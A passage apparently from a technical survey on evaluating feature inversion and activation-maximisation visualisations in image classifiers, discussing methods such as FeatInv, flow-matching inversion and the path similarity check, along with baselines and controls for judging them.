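Conversely, a decoder can add things that were never in the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted HOG, a hand-designed description of the edges in an image, which they computed from greyscale copies. The decoder still produced colour images, often with the correct colours for sky, sea, grass and trees. It left other areas grey, including some people, and occasionally got a colour wrong. All of this colour came from the training photographs, so comparing a reconstructed lawn with the original would wrongly suggest that the decoder had recovered its colour from HOG.

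As a control for the decoder's own limits, they trained the same decoders again but let the classifier's weights change too, optimising the whole system for reconstruction. The errors in the later layers fell sharply. The original errors there were therefore largely due to information CaffeNet had discarded in learning to classify, not to the decoder or the size of the layer.

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributed the blur to averaging and added a second network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues used a decoder of this kind as their generator for activation maximisation. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) instead modelled a distribution of inputs for each activation pattern. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) similarly models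 each step back through the layers as a random draw, because many images lead to the same activations.

Plain decoders are still useful when one good reconstruction is enough. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) uses one to turn activations from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, back into pixels. The decoder accurately reconstructs images like those in its training set, but may distort the colours of others.

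### FeatInv

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate images that fit a given activation pattern. The pattern comes from the classifier's last layer with a spatial layout, which in ResNet50 gives a feature map of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 activations each. The method interpolates this map to 32 by 32 positions, and a small convolutional network converts the 2,048 values at each position into 320 to fit the diffusion model's internal format.

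The diffusion model was MiniSD, a version of Stable Diffusion that makes images of 256 by 256 pixels. Neukirch and colleagues froze its weights and attached a ControlNet, a trainable copy of some of its blocks that receives the feature map and adds its outputs to those of the frozen blocks. The weights of the connecting layers start at zero, so the ControlNet has no effect at first. The researchers then added noise to ImageNet photographs and trained the ControlNet to help predict that noise from each photograph's feature map. Training took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics cards, and each combination of classifier and layer needs its own run.

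The model reconstructs a photograph in 50 denoising steps, guided by the feature map and a text prompt that is the same for every image. Different starting noise gives a different image. Unlike the search, this procedure never compares the finished image's activations with the target, so a good match depends on what the ControlNet has learned.

Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They measured the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations at each position, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They also measured how often the classifier's top category for the photograph was among its top five for the reconstruction. In addition, they trained versions on pooled activations, which are averaged over all positions and so contain no information about layout.

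| Classifier | Activations | Median cosine | Top-5 agreement | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | spatial | 0.40 | 87% | 63% |
| ConvNeXt | spatial | 0.61 | 94% | 76% |
| SwinV2 | spatial | 0.57 | 95% | 81% |
| ResNet50 | pooled | 0.09 | 47% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | pooled | 0.18 | 42% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | pooled | 0.14 | 47% | 23% |

Reconstructions from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and SwinV2, a vision transformer, closely resembled the photographs, including their colours and fine detail. Those from ResNet50 had the right layout but often different colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues conclude that the newer networks represent images in a qualitatively different way.

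### What the FeatInv scores mean

A cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 is a loose match. If the cosine between two patterns is $c$, the best rescaling of one to fit the other still leaves a share $1 - c^2$ of the other's squared size unexplained, which is 63% for ConvNeXt's 0.61 and 84% for ResNet50's 0.40. Mahendran and Vedaldi reduced their error to 10–20% with their searches, though on an older network and with images that were less natural.

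The cosine between two unrelated photographs is also unclear. ResNet50's activations at this layer are never negative, which pushes the cosine between any two images above zero, while ConvNeXt's can have either sign. An evaluator should measure the cosine between different photographs of the same category in each network before treating the gap between 0.40 and 0.61 as a difference in what the networks retain.

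Neukirch and colleagues consider the classifier's output the most reliable measure, because some parts of the activation pattern matter more to the classifier than others. A reconstruction that matches the activations only loosely might indeed preserve the parts that matter. But a control in the paper's appendix undermines the top-5 figures. They had MiniSD generate 10,000 images from prompts that named each category, without using any activations. The last row below shows how often each classifier recognised the named category. The other rows come from their cross-model test, which tested each classifier on reconstructions made from the activations of all three.

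| Image made from | Judged by ResNet50 (top-5 / top-1) | Judged by ConvNeXt | Judged by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 activations | 87% / 63% | 85% / 60% | 87% / 65% |
| ConvNeXt activations | 92% / 72% | 94% / 76% | 95% / 80% |
| SwinV2 activations | 94% / 77% | 95% / 79% | 95% / 81% |
| Category name only | 89% / 68% | 92% / 71% | 93% / 72% |

For ResNet50, prompting with the category name scored slightly higher than using the activations. For the other two classifiers, using the activations raised top-5 agreement by only two points and top-1 agreement by five to nine. The measures differ a little, because the last row counts matches with the category in the prompt and the others count matches with the classifier's choice for the photograph. Still, a reconstruction could apparently score about 90% by showing a typical member of the right category.

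Neukirch and colleagues regard agreement between classifiers as a sign of robustness. But ResNet50 agreed more often with reconstructions from SwinV2's activations (94%) than with those from its own (87%), which suggests that the score mostly measures how clearly the image shows its category. MiniSD can supply plausible fur, feathers or wheels that all three classifiers recognise, so their agreement can't show whether a detail came from the activations or from the generator.

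The pooled results need similar care. These classifiers calculate their category scores from the pooled activations, so the pooled pattern contains everything needed for perfect agreement. A score of 47% shows that the generator didn't use this information well. It doesn't show that the information was missing. (The comparison of pooled and spatial activations does show that the feature map controls the layout, because the generator was the same in both cases.)

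Several controls would help to separate the two sources of detail:

- **Other photographs of the same category.** Check whether the reconstruction's activations are closer to those of its own photograph than to those of others in its category. Typical category content gives no advantage here.
- **Repeated samples.** Make several reconstructions from the same activations with different noise, and several images from the category name. Details that stay constant in the first set and vary in the second probably come from the activations.
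- **A known edit.** Change one detail in the photograph, such as the colour of a dog's collar, and reconstruct both versions from the same noise. If the collar in the reconstruction doesn't change, its colour came from elsewhere.
- **Different priors.** Invert the same target with several priors and be suspicious of anything that appears with only one of them.

Neukirch and colleagues applied a version of the known edit to the activations themselves. They reduced one component of the feature map to 25% of its strength, reconstructed the original and altered maps from the same noise, and repeated this five times. The median difference between the paired images showed where the component affected the image. For photographs of indigo buntings, three components corresponded roughly to the background, the bird, and the branches.

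*Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a study of decoding images from brain recordings, compares priors by running the inversion with no prior, with an untrained network whose architecture alone favours natural-looking images, and with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. A similar comparison could help explain another of FeatInv's results. When Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed artworks from ConvNeXt's activations, the content was mostly right but the style changed. Either the activations had lost the style, or a ControlNet trained on photographs could not reproduce it.

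### Starting from a predicted image

Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) address the missing detail more directly in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*. They consider cameras that send a server a network's activations instead of the image, and want to recover an image that people and other vision models can use. They state that activations don't determine every detail and that the method must generate the rest.

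Their method has two stages, both of which operate on a compressed version $z$ of the image. The first predicts the average $\mu$ of the images that fit the activations, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder does, and also how those images vary around it. A random starting point is then

$$z_0 = \mu(\Phi_0) + A(\Phi_0)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and the matrix $A$ determines how much the noise affects each part of the image and which nearby parts vary together. The second stage uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns a velocity that carries $z$ from the starting point to a realistic image:

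$$\frac{dz_t}{dt} = v(z_t, t;\, \Phi_0, \sigma)$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is a map of the uncertainty at each position, calculated from $A$. During training, $z_t$ lies on a straight line between a starting point $z_0$ and the real image $z_1$, and $v$ learns to predict $z_1 - z_0$. The velocity network also receives the activations, so they influence the whole path, not only the starting point. An evaluator could display $\sigma$ next to the reconstruction to show which parts the activations determine least.

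Perera and colleagues tested this on five networks with 4,474 ImageNet images, and retrained earlier methods, including FeatInv, under the same conditions. For ConvNeXt, the new method's cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the original and reconstructed activations was 0.052, compared with 0.073 for FeatInv. For DINOv3, it was 0.041, compared with 0.063. The new method also reduced LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance from the original photographs, from 0.346 to 0.171 for ConvNeXt. On Swin, however, another method, FIA-Flow, matched the original activations more closely, with a distance of 0.567 compared with 0.591. The image sizes and training sets differ from those in FeatInv's original test, so these distances are not comparable with the cosines reported there.

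An ablation by Perera and colleagues illustrates the problem with averages. When they started from $\mu$ alone, without noise, the reconstructions had higher pixel accuracy than those of the full method, but the distance between their activations and those of the photographs rose from 0.052 to 0.085.

Their results also show that a reconstruction can look natural without closely matching the original photograph. On all five networks, FeatInv scored highest on MUSIQ, a program that rates image quality without access to the original, although its images were much further from the photographs. In another test, Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's activations heavily before inverting them. The perceptual distance to the photographs roughly doubled, from 0.171 to 0.353. The Fréchet distance, which measures how far a set of images is from real ones, rose from 4.2 to 10.3, not far above FeatInv's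 8.7 with intact activations. The generator had to fill in more of the image but still produced fairly realistic results.

### Working back through the photograph's own computation

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, argues that searching for any image that matches the chosen activations is the wrong approach, because so many images do. Shu asks the narrower question of which structures in a given photograph those activations reflect. The answer should depend on how the network processed the photograph, so the method works backwards through that computation.

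It moves back one layer at a time. Let $H_u$ be the activations of a layer with $C_u$ channels, and let $J$ describe how small changes in the previous layer would affect them, calculated at the photograph. An ordinary backward pass gives

$$R_v = J^{\top}\frac{H_u}{C_u}$$

which measures sensitivity and is not an estimate of the previous layer's activations $H_v$. Shu therefore fits a matrix $G$ that converts one into the other, by minimising

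$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G R_v - H_v\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert G\rVert^2$$

over 4,096 photographs. (The full method fits a separate matrix for each spatial frequency.) A second set of matrices corrects part of the remaining error. After this preparation, a single backward pass leads from the chosen layer to the pixels, without a search.

Shu compared the method with a 2,000-step search on 16 photographs, using the ResNet18 network. The search matched the target activations with a cosine of 0.958, but the pixels of its images had a cosine of only 0.035 with the photographs. Searches that started from different noise produced very different images, with an average cosine of 0.101 between them. The new method reached a pixel cosine of 0.939 and took 0.139 seconds per image, compared with 24.4 seconds for the search, which makes it about 176 times faster, not counting the preparation.

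Shu acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like, because the new method has extra information from $J$, which depends on the photograph. In a network with ReLU units, $J$ reflects which neurons were active in the earlier layers, and that pattern can contain a great deal of information about the image that is missing from the chosen layer.

Shu tested this by combining the activations from photograph A with the $J$ matrices from photograph B. On ResNet18, the resulting image had a pixel cosine of 0.939 with B and 0.034 with A, so the activations had almost no influence on which photograph it resembled. They had more influence in a vision transformer, but the image still resembled B more than A. A close resemblance to the photograph is therefore weak evidence that the layer retained the photograph's content.

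A poor resemblance is also hard to interpret. For a ConvNeXt trained on photographs of pets, the pixel cosine was only 0.288, but Shu argues from a further test with shuffled $J$ matrices that the inversion had not failed. If so, resemblance to the photograph can't be used to score this method, whether it is strong or poor.

The method is better suited to comparing channels within one photograph. The output was zero when the target was zero, and different channels gave different images. Shu also found that disabling the channels that contributed most to a prediction weakened it more than disabling random ones, in all 48 combinations of network, layer and group size tested. This supports the choice of channels but doesn't validate the images, which weren't used in the test.

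Shu's objection is fair when someone presents a single pre-image as *the* inverse of a layer. It applies less to Mahendran and Vedaldi, who compared several pre-images.

### Recovering images from noisy activations

An inversion can also succeed when the target activations are badly wrong. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the activations of 64 ImageNet photographs, then searched for the image whose activations best matched the noisy ones. Their prior was mostly an untrained network, like the one in *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*.

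In the lower layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, the original photographs were still recoverable when the correlation between the noisy and original activations had fallen to 0.3. For independent noise, this means the noise is about three times as strong as the signal. The recovered pixels had a correlation above 0.9 with the originals. In some lower and middle layers, recovery was nearly perfect even at an activation correlation of 0.2. Onoo and colleagues found similar tolerance in the lower to middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP, but less in deep layers.

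They attribute this to redundancy, and illustrate it with a model of 100 neurons that respond to different positions along a line. The possible positions produce patterns that form only a thin curve in a 100-dimensional space. Random noise mostly moves a pattern off the curve rather than along it, so the nearest point on the curve is still close to the original. Photographs probably occupy a similarly small part of the space of activations.

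The image prior could also have helped by steering the search back to natural images. Onoo and colleagues tested this by adding noise directly to the pixels and recovering the image with the same prior, and the tolerance was much smaller than in VGG19's middle layers. The prior may matter more for their finding that images of pure noise had no tolerance at all. An untrained network of this kind does not readily produce noise, so the search might have failed on those images whatever the activations contained.

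This tolerance doesn't justify the loose matches in FeatInv. Onoo and colleagues compared a photograph's activations with a noisy pattern that probably no image produces, whereas FeatInv's cosine of 0.40 is between the activations of two actual images. The network responds differently to those two images, even if they look alike to people.

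## Choosing the natural images to compare with

An inversion can be compared with its source photograph, but an image made by activation maximisation has no source photograph, so the evaluator has to choose which photographs to compare it with. The choice affects the result, because a visualisation can resemble the photographs that activate a unit most and still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to the rest.

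### Four kinds of reference

In the table, $\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset of photographs, $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, $\Phi(x)$ is the pattern across the whole layer and $\Phi_0$ is a target pattern.

| Reference | Selection rule | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | the $x$ in $\mathcal{D}$ with the highest $a(x)$ | Which real images activate the unit most? |
| Images at a chosen level | the $x$ in $\mathcal{D}$ with $a(x)$ within $\delta$ of a level $c$ | What activates the unit weakly or moderately? |
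| Nearest whole-layer match | the $x$ in $\mathcal{D}$ with the smallest $\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert$ | Which real image comes closest to the target across the layer? |
| Original photograph | $x_0$, where $\Phi_0 = \Phi(x_0)$ | How well does a reconstruction match its source? |

Researchers usually check activation maximisation against top images, the dataset images that activate a unit most, since both come from a search for the highest activation. *Feature Visualization* treats a dataset search as the most extreme image prior, one that permits only existing images. But the top nine photographs from a dataset of 50,000 make up less than 0.02% of it, and they can leave out things that affect the unit more weakly.

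O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a classifier on pictures of white squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training pictures, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so position helped predict the shape. The six test pictures that most activated the square neuron were all large squares, and nothing about them suggested that position mattered. The classifier's accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, because a mild bias of this kind slightly improved its score on unbiased pictures. But when the researchers drew six pictures at random from around the point where the neuron's output changes sign, three were other shapes on the left. Six pictures are a tiny sample, but the pattern makes sense because position probably adds little when the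 shape is obvious and more when it isn't.

The images also change further down the ranking in networks trained on photographs. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduces a method for labelling neurons automatically. Its labels fitted photographs from the top 0.1% of activations well, but photographs from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things, only loosely related to the label. Labels for simple properties such as colour fitted these lower-ranked photographs better than labels for complex properties did.

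This drift does not necessarily mean that a neuron is polysemantic. *CLIP-Dissect* points out that its dataset contains few images of each complex concept. The ImageNet validation set, for instance, has 50,000 photographs, of which only 50 (0.1%) belong to each category. Even if a neuron detected one category perfectly, nine-tenths of the photographs in its top 1% would show something else. The evaluator should therefore estimate how many photographs of the concept the dataset contains before concluding that the neuron has several meanings.

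An evaluator who chooses references at several activation levels also has to decide how to space the levels. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) reports that evenly spaced steps between the lowest and highest observed activations gave more informative images than steps with equal numbers of observations between them. Most activations are at or near zero, so the equal-count steps bunched up there. The researchers compared synthetic images by eye, but activations for photographs have the same imbalance. With even spacing, the highest levels may contain only a few photographs, so it is worth reporting the number at each level.

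In *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2019) call the set of inputs that excite a neuron to a given level its "inverse set", and explore it by generating samples. Photographs in a dataset that excite the neuron to that level belong to the same set, so they are a natural comparison for the images that EnergyDPS generates.

A single neuron's activation gives little information about the rest of the layer. Photographs of a dog and a rug might activate a fur neuron equally but activate hundreds of other neurons differently. The nearest whole-layer match is the natural image whose activations across all the layer's neurons are closest to a target set. The target activations can come from a photograph or a synthetic image. If they come from a visualisation, the evaluator learns which real image produces the most similar activations.

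The original photograph is the most specific reference, and here too the comparison should be between activations, not pixels.

### From a dataset to a set of references

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) describe in unusual detail how they selected top natural images for an experiment in which people predicted the activations of channels in InceptionV1. Their procedure is a good starting point, though other kinds of reference need extra steps.

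The reference images came from the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, which were not used to train the network. This choice limits the comparison, because ImageNet photographs provide little evidence about how a unit responds to X-rays or satellite images. If a unit seems to respond to something uncommon, a larger or more specialised dataset may be necessary.

The evaluator then crops each photograph to the region that the unit can respond to. A neuron in an early convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image, so cropping removes surroundings that cannot have affected it. For a channel, the evaluator can centre the crop on the position with the highest activation. Cropping helps less in late layers, where the region tends to be broad and less informative, as Neukirch and colleagues note. Borowski and colleagues kept most of each photograph, resizing it to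 256 by 256 pixels and using the central 224 by 224.

Next, the evaluator records the unit's activation for every photograph, using the same measure as for the synthetic image. Borowski and colleagues averaged each channel's map into one number, and they had generated their synthetic images to maximise the same average. If they had ranked the photographs by the highest value in the map instead, the two sets of images would have reflected different measures of activation. They also recorded activations before the ReLU step, because after it the photographs with the lowest activations would all have been tied at zero.

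It is best to store all these activations, not just the highest ones. The full set shows how often the unit is active, which activation levels are common, and how far the synthetic image's activation lies above the natural range.

To avoid relying on the same nine top photographs for every participant, Borowski and colleagues planned to take the 200 photographs with the highest activations and sort them by strength into ten bins of 20. Each participant would see one photograph from each bin, nine as references and one as a test image. This would give 20 different sets with a similar spread of activations. After the experiments, the researchers discovered and reported a coding error that had reduced the 200 photographs to 110. They selected photographs with the lowest activations in the same way.

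Several frames of the same scene can fill the top of a ranking and make a unit look more specific than it is, so the evaluator should check for duplicates. This check should use the pixels or a different network. If it used the layer under test, two different-looking photographs with nearly the same activations would count as duplicates, even though they are the kind of match the evaluator hopes to find.

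For references at a chosen activation level, the evaluator must also set the tolerance $\delta$. One way is to shift or slightly resize some photographs and measure how much their activations change. If such changes typically move the activation by 0.3, a tolerance of 0.1 would often exclude a near copy of an accepted photograph. Too wide a tolerance mixes activation levels that may have different content. For a whole-layer match, the same test measures how far harmless changes to a photograph can move its activations.

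The test photographs should be separate from any used to build the method, whether as training data, as a source of image statistics or as starting points for a search. They should also be separate from any used to choose its settings. A simple way to do this is to build the method with the training set, choose settings on half of the validation set and test on the other half.

Separate datasets can still overlap. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, trained a model to reconstruct document pages from the lists of numbers that a search system stores for them. Their training and test pages came from different sources, but when they looked up the nearest training page for each of their 2,000 test pages, eight had a nearly identical match. Removing those eight changed none of the reported results.

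### Exact matches and the nearest real image

A large dataset usually contains many photographs at any activation level that a unit commonly reaches. Finding a photograph that matches a whole layer is much harder. The ResNet50 feature map that Neukirch and colleagues inverted has 100,352 values. These values depend on one another, but suppose that a match required only 40 independent properties to be close enough, and that a random photograph had a 50% chance on each. All 40 would then match in about one of every $2^{40}$ (1.1 trillion) photographs, while ImageNet's training set has about 1.3 million.

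In practice, then, the evaluator has to settle for the nearest real image. Its distance from the target is still a useful baseline. If $\hat{x}$ is the synthetic image, the evaluator can report the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \Phi(\hat{x}) - \Phi_0 \rVert}{\min_{x \in \mathcal{D},\, x \neq x_0} \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert}$$

If $\rho$ is below 1, the synthetic image matches the target more closely than any other photograph in the dataset does. If it is above 1, the evaluator could have found a closer match in the dataset. The nearest photograph tends to be closer in a larger dataset, so the ratio means little unless the report also gives the dataset's size.

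The nearest other photograph also works as a baseline for cosine similarity. FeatInv's median of 0.61 for ConvNeXt would be impressive if that photograph typically reached 0.3, but disappointing if it reached 0.7.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained diffusion models to generate images from the 2,048 pooled activations of a ResNet50. To judge whether the generated images were close to the target, they also measured, as baselines, the target's distance from random photographs, photographs of the same category, the closest photograph in the ImageNet training set, and altered copies of the original. They showed these distances for two networks trained without category labels, DINO and SimCLR. In both, the generated images were closer to the target than the closest training photograph was.

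Bordes and colleagues also ranked photographs by how close their activations were to those of each generated image, and noted the position of the original. Its average rank was 1.00 for DINO, meaning that it nearly always came first, and 5.65 for a network trained with category labels. They suggest that the second rank is higher because training with labels gives many photographs of a category similar activations, so even a small error can bring a different photograph closer. Since a rank depends on how close together the layer places different photographs as well as on the accuracy of the reconstruction, it should be reported together with the distances.

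In the work by Liu and colleagues, a baseline changed the conclusion. They attacked two search systems and compared each reconstructed page with the training page whose stored numbers were nearest to the target's. For one system, the reconstructions recovered 47% of the words on the original pages. For the other, they recovered fewer words than the nearest training pages shared with the originals, so looking up the nearest page was a better way to recover the text. These weaker reconstructions still clearly contained information about the specific page, because when the researchers used them as search queries, the system ranked the correct page first among 19,252 in 70.2% of cases.

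### Why matching the activation is not enough

Since synthetic images usually have higher activations than photographs, it may seem fairer to stop the search when it reaches a natural level. A unit with only two inputs shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the unit computes

$$a(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$$

and that in natural inputs $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1, while $x_2$ lies between −0.02 and 0.02. For instance, $x_1$ might measure how much fur an image contains, and $x_2$ the strength of a faint, fine texture. The highest natural activation is 1.2, at the point (1, 0.02), and $x_1$ contributes 1.0 of it.

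If the search can use any input of length one, the highest activation is $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10.05, at about (0.10, 0.995). Almost all of this activation comes from $x_2$, so the visualisation shows the fine texture and hardly any fur.

Stopping the search early doesn't help, because the gradient is (1, 10) everywhere, so a search that starts from zero always moves ten times as far in $x_2$ as in $x_1$. It reaches the natural maximum activation of 1.2 at about (0.012, 0.119), where $x_2$ is six times its natural limit and $x_1$ is close to zero. The nearest natural input, (0.012, 0.02), has an activation of only 0.21.

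A limit on the inputs would have worked better. If the search has to keep both values within their natural ranges, it ends at (1, 0.02), which is also the top natural input. This limit is an image prior, and setting it requires knowing what is natural.

The unconstrained result still describes the unit correctly, because a change in $x_2$ has ten times the effect of the same change in $x_1$. But real inputs hardly vary in $x_2$. If both inputs are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, $x_1$ accounts for about 86% of the variance in the unit's natural activations. Someone who wants to predict the unit's response to photographs needs to know about the fur, while someone looking for ways to fool the network may care more about the texture.

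Borowski and colleagues encountered the same problem in InceptionV1. Their synthetic images nearly always produced activations about ten times as high as the natural images did. When they stopped the search at roughly matching activations, the resulting images looked no more natural than the usual visualisations, had much less colour contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features. To compare images at equal activations, an evaluator therefore needs a method that keeps the synthetic image natural while aiming for a given activation level.

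A similar gap appears in a network that predicts brain activity. TRIBE v2, from Meta, takes in a video and predicts the responses that a brain scan would record at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, searched for still images that would maximise the predicted response of one region relative to the rest. They didn't use a trained generator, because any face in the result might then have come from the generator. For the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects, the search produced eyes, noses and mouths. They compared the predicted response with those for a few other images:

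| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image had about four times the predicted response of the photograph. This ratio is rough because it rests on a single portrait, which the researchers had not selected for a high response. The best of several thousand face photographs might come much closer. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts, and zero here is the average response. Measured from the response to the noise images, the ratio is 3.6. All four numbers are predictions, since nobody showed these images to a person in a scanner. Bladon and Bent present the natural faces only as a guide to scale.

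They also found that the search with the highest activation did not always give the most recognisable face, and they recommend choosing representative images by inspection. That is reasonable for an illustration, but an evaluator should choose images by a fixed rule or use the results of every search.

### The case against natural references

One weakness of natural reference images is that they may not separate what causes a neuron to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause. *Feature Visualization* warns about this problem, and researchers have since tested it by covering parts of photographs. If every bird in a dataset sits on a branch, a thousand top images are no better than ten for telling whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch. The evaluator needs photographs of each without the other, such as birds in flight and empty branches.

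Marking where in the photograph the unit is active can also mislead. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied features in CLIP's vision transformer. Its attention layers pass information between patches of the image, so a feature can be active at one patch because of something elsewhere. One feature, which they labelled "Despair", was most active at a patch of background floor. Their method, CaFE, traces an activation back through the network and calculates how much each patch contributed. It attributed the activation to spilled pills in another part of the picture. The researchers report that the feature was active only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face.

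One test of CaFE started with a blank image and added patches of the photograph in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when patches were added in CaFE's order than when those with the highest activations were added first. A few patches on a blank background are a very unnatural input, so this is imperfect evidence about ordinary photographs.

Most features did not have this problem. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer for ones whose most active patches were in a different place from the cause. They found few before the ninth layer, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They acknowledge that these judgements were subjective. For a transformer, the evaluator can check a crop by running it through the network again. If the activation falls sharply, the crop probably excludes the cause.

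The dataset may also lack the images that would activate a unit most strongly. If a unit responds to something that appears in one photograph in ten million, a set of 50,000 will almost certainly contain no examples. The unit's top images will show things that activate it less, and the evaluator won't be able to tell from them what is missing. A visualisation can suggest what to look for, and the evaluator can then collect photographs of it from elsewhere and measure how strongly they activate the unit.

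In other cases, the right images are in the dataset but have no obvious theme. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* describes such a case in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. The paper's method, latent visualisation by optimisation, adapts activation maximisation to diffusion models. A feature may be active at only some denoising steps, so the method first records how often each feature is among the 20 most active at each step, and selects up to three peaks.

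At each peak, the search adjusts a latent $z$ to raise the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature. The model normally receives a noisy latent at that stage, so the computer can add fresh noise before every update:

$$z_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets how much of the clean latent remains at step $t$. The noise improved some visualisations and spoiled others, so the researchers tried searching with and without it. The starting point mattered more. They began with an image the model had generated while they artificially strengthened the feature. When they started from random noise instead, every search they tried ended in noise.

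For feature 9984, the method produced delicate coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The training images that activated the feature had no object or texture in common, only a diagonal composition, which is easy to overlook in such varied pictures. An evaluator who saw only these images might have concluded that the feature was polysemantic.

The strongest visualisation had an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use, so it could be misleading in the same way as the two-input example. The starting images had no consistent diagonal structure, which makes it less likely that the strokes came from them. But the researchers compared the two sets of images by eye, and a person who expects diagonals can find them in many pictures. Mirroring the training images from left to right would be a stricter test. This keeps the objects, colours and textures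 but reverses the diagonal, so the feature's activation should fall if it responds to that direction.

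## Comparing visualisations and natural images inside the network

People who compare a visualisation with photographs by eye may see the resemblance they expect. An evaluator can also feed the visualisation back into the network, record the network's activations at every layer, and calculate how closely they match those for the reference images.

### The path similarity check

Geirhos and colleagues designed a check of this kind with their fooling circuit in mind. In that circuit, the feather unit's visualisation activates doughnut neurons in the earlier layers, so comparing those layers' activations for the visualisation and for feather photographs would reveal the mismatch. They use the check to look for similar mismatches in ordinary networks.

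Geirhos and colleagues studied neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each neuron has a known category. They made visualisations of these neurons with the method from *Feature Visualization* and compared the resulting activations with those from photographs, one layer at a time. They measured similarity with Spearman's correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank in the layer. The correlation is 1 if the neurons rank in the same order for both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Visualisations tend to produce much higher activations than photographs, but a uniform increase doesn't affect the ranks.

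A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even unrelated photographs have something in common, and how much depends on the layer. The check therefore uses two baselines: the average correlation between photographs of the same category, $r_\ell^{\text{same}}$, and between photographs of different categories, $r_\ell^{\text{diff}}$. If $r_\ell^{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between a category's visualisations and its photographs at layer $\ell$, the score is

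$$s_\ell = \frac{r_\ell^{\text{vis}} - r_\ell^{\text{diff}}}{r_\ell^{\text{same}} - r_\ell^{\text{diff}}}$$

Suppose that at one layer, the average correlation is 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and a photograph from another category, and 0.23 between a cat visualisation and a cat photograph. The score is (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20), or 0.10. The visualisation is only a tenth of the way from an unrelated photograph to a typical cat photograph, even though 0.23 is almost half of 0.50.

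Comparing every pair of photographs at all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues chose 10 categories at random, made 10 visualisations for each, and used a sample of the possible pairs. They excluded photographs that the network misclassified and a few layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01.

In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations resembled photographs of their own category only about as much as photographs of other categories did, but similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, led to the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but argue that it should at least match them in the layers that respond to object parts. They conclude that these visualisations do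 not explain how the network processes natural images.

The rise in similarity in the later layers is weak evidence for the method. The search maximises the activation of a neuron in the last layer, which is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. An image that strongly activates this neuron will therefore tend to produce activations similar to those of the category's photographs in the final layers, even if its activations in earlier layers differ.

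The result covers one visualisation method, one network and ten last-layer neurons, so it may not hold for MACO, methods that use a generator, or hidden units. For a hidden unit, which has no category, an evaluator could use the unit's top photographs for the same-category baseline and random photographs for the other. If the unit is polysemantic, it would be better to group the top photographs first, because a mixture of cats and cars would lower the baseline.

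The correlation compares neurons position by position, so a visualisation with cat faces scattered across it might score poorly even if it activates the right channels. Averaging each channel over its positions before calculating the correlation would show how much the layout matters. The score is also unstable when the baselines are close together. If they were 0.22 and 0.20, a visualisation with a correlation of 0.23 would score 1.5, and one with 0.19 would score −0.5. The raw correlations are therefore worth reporting too, as Geirhos and colleagues do.

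### Scores above 1

Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the check on every new visualisation method. *Feature Accentuation* reports a version that uses Pearson correlation and averages over all layers. Ordinary visualisations again did poorly. Accentuated images did better than the real photographs, which is equivalent to a score above 1, and the paper calls them "supernatural".

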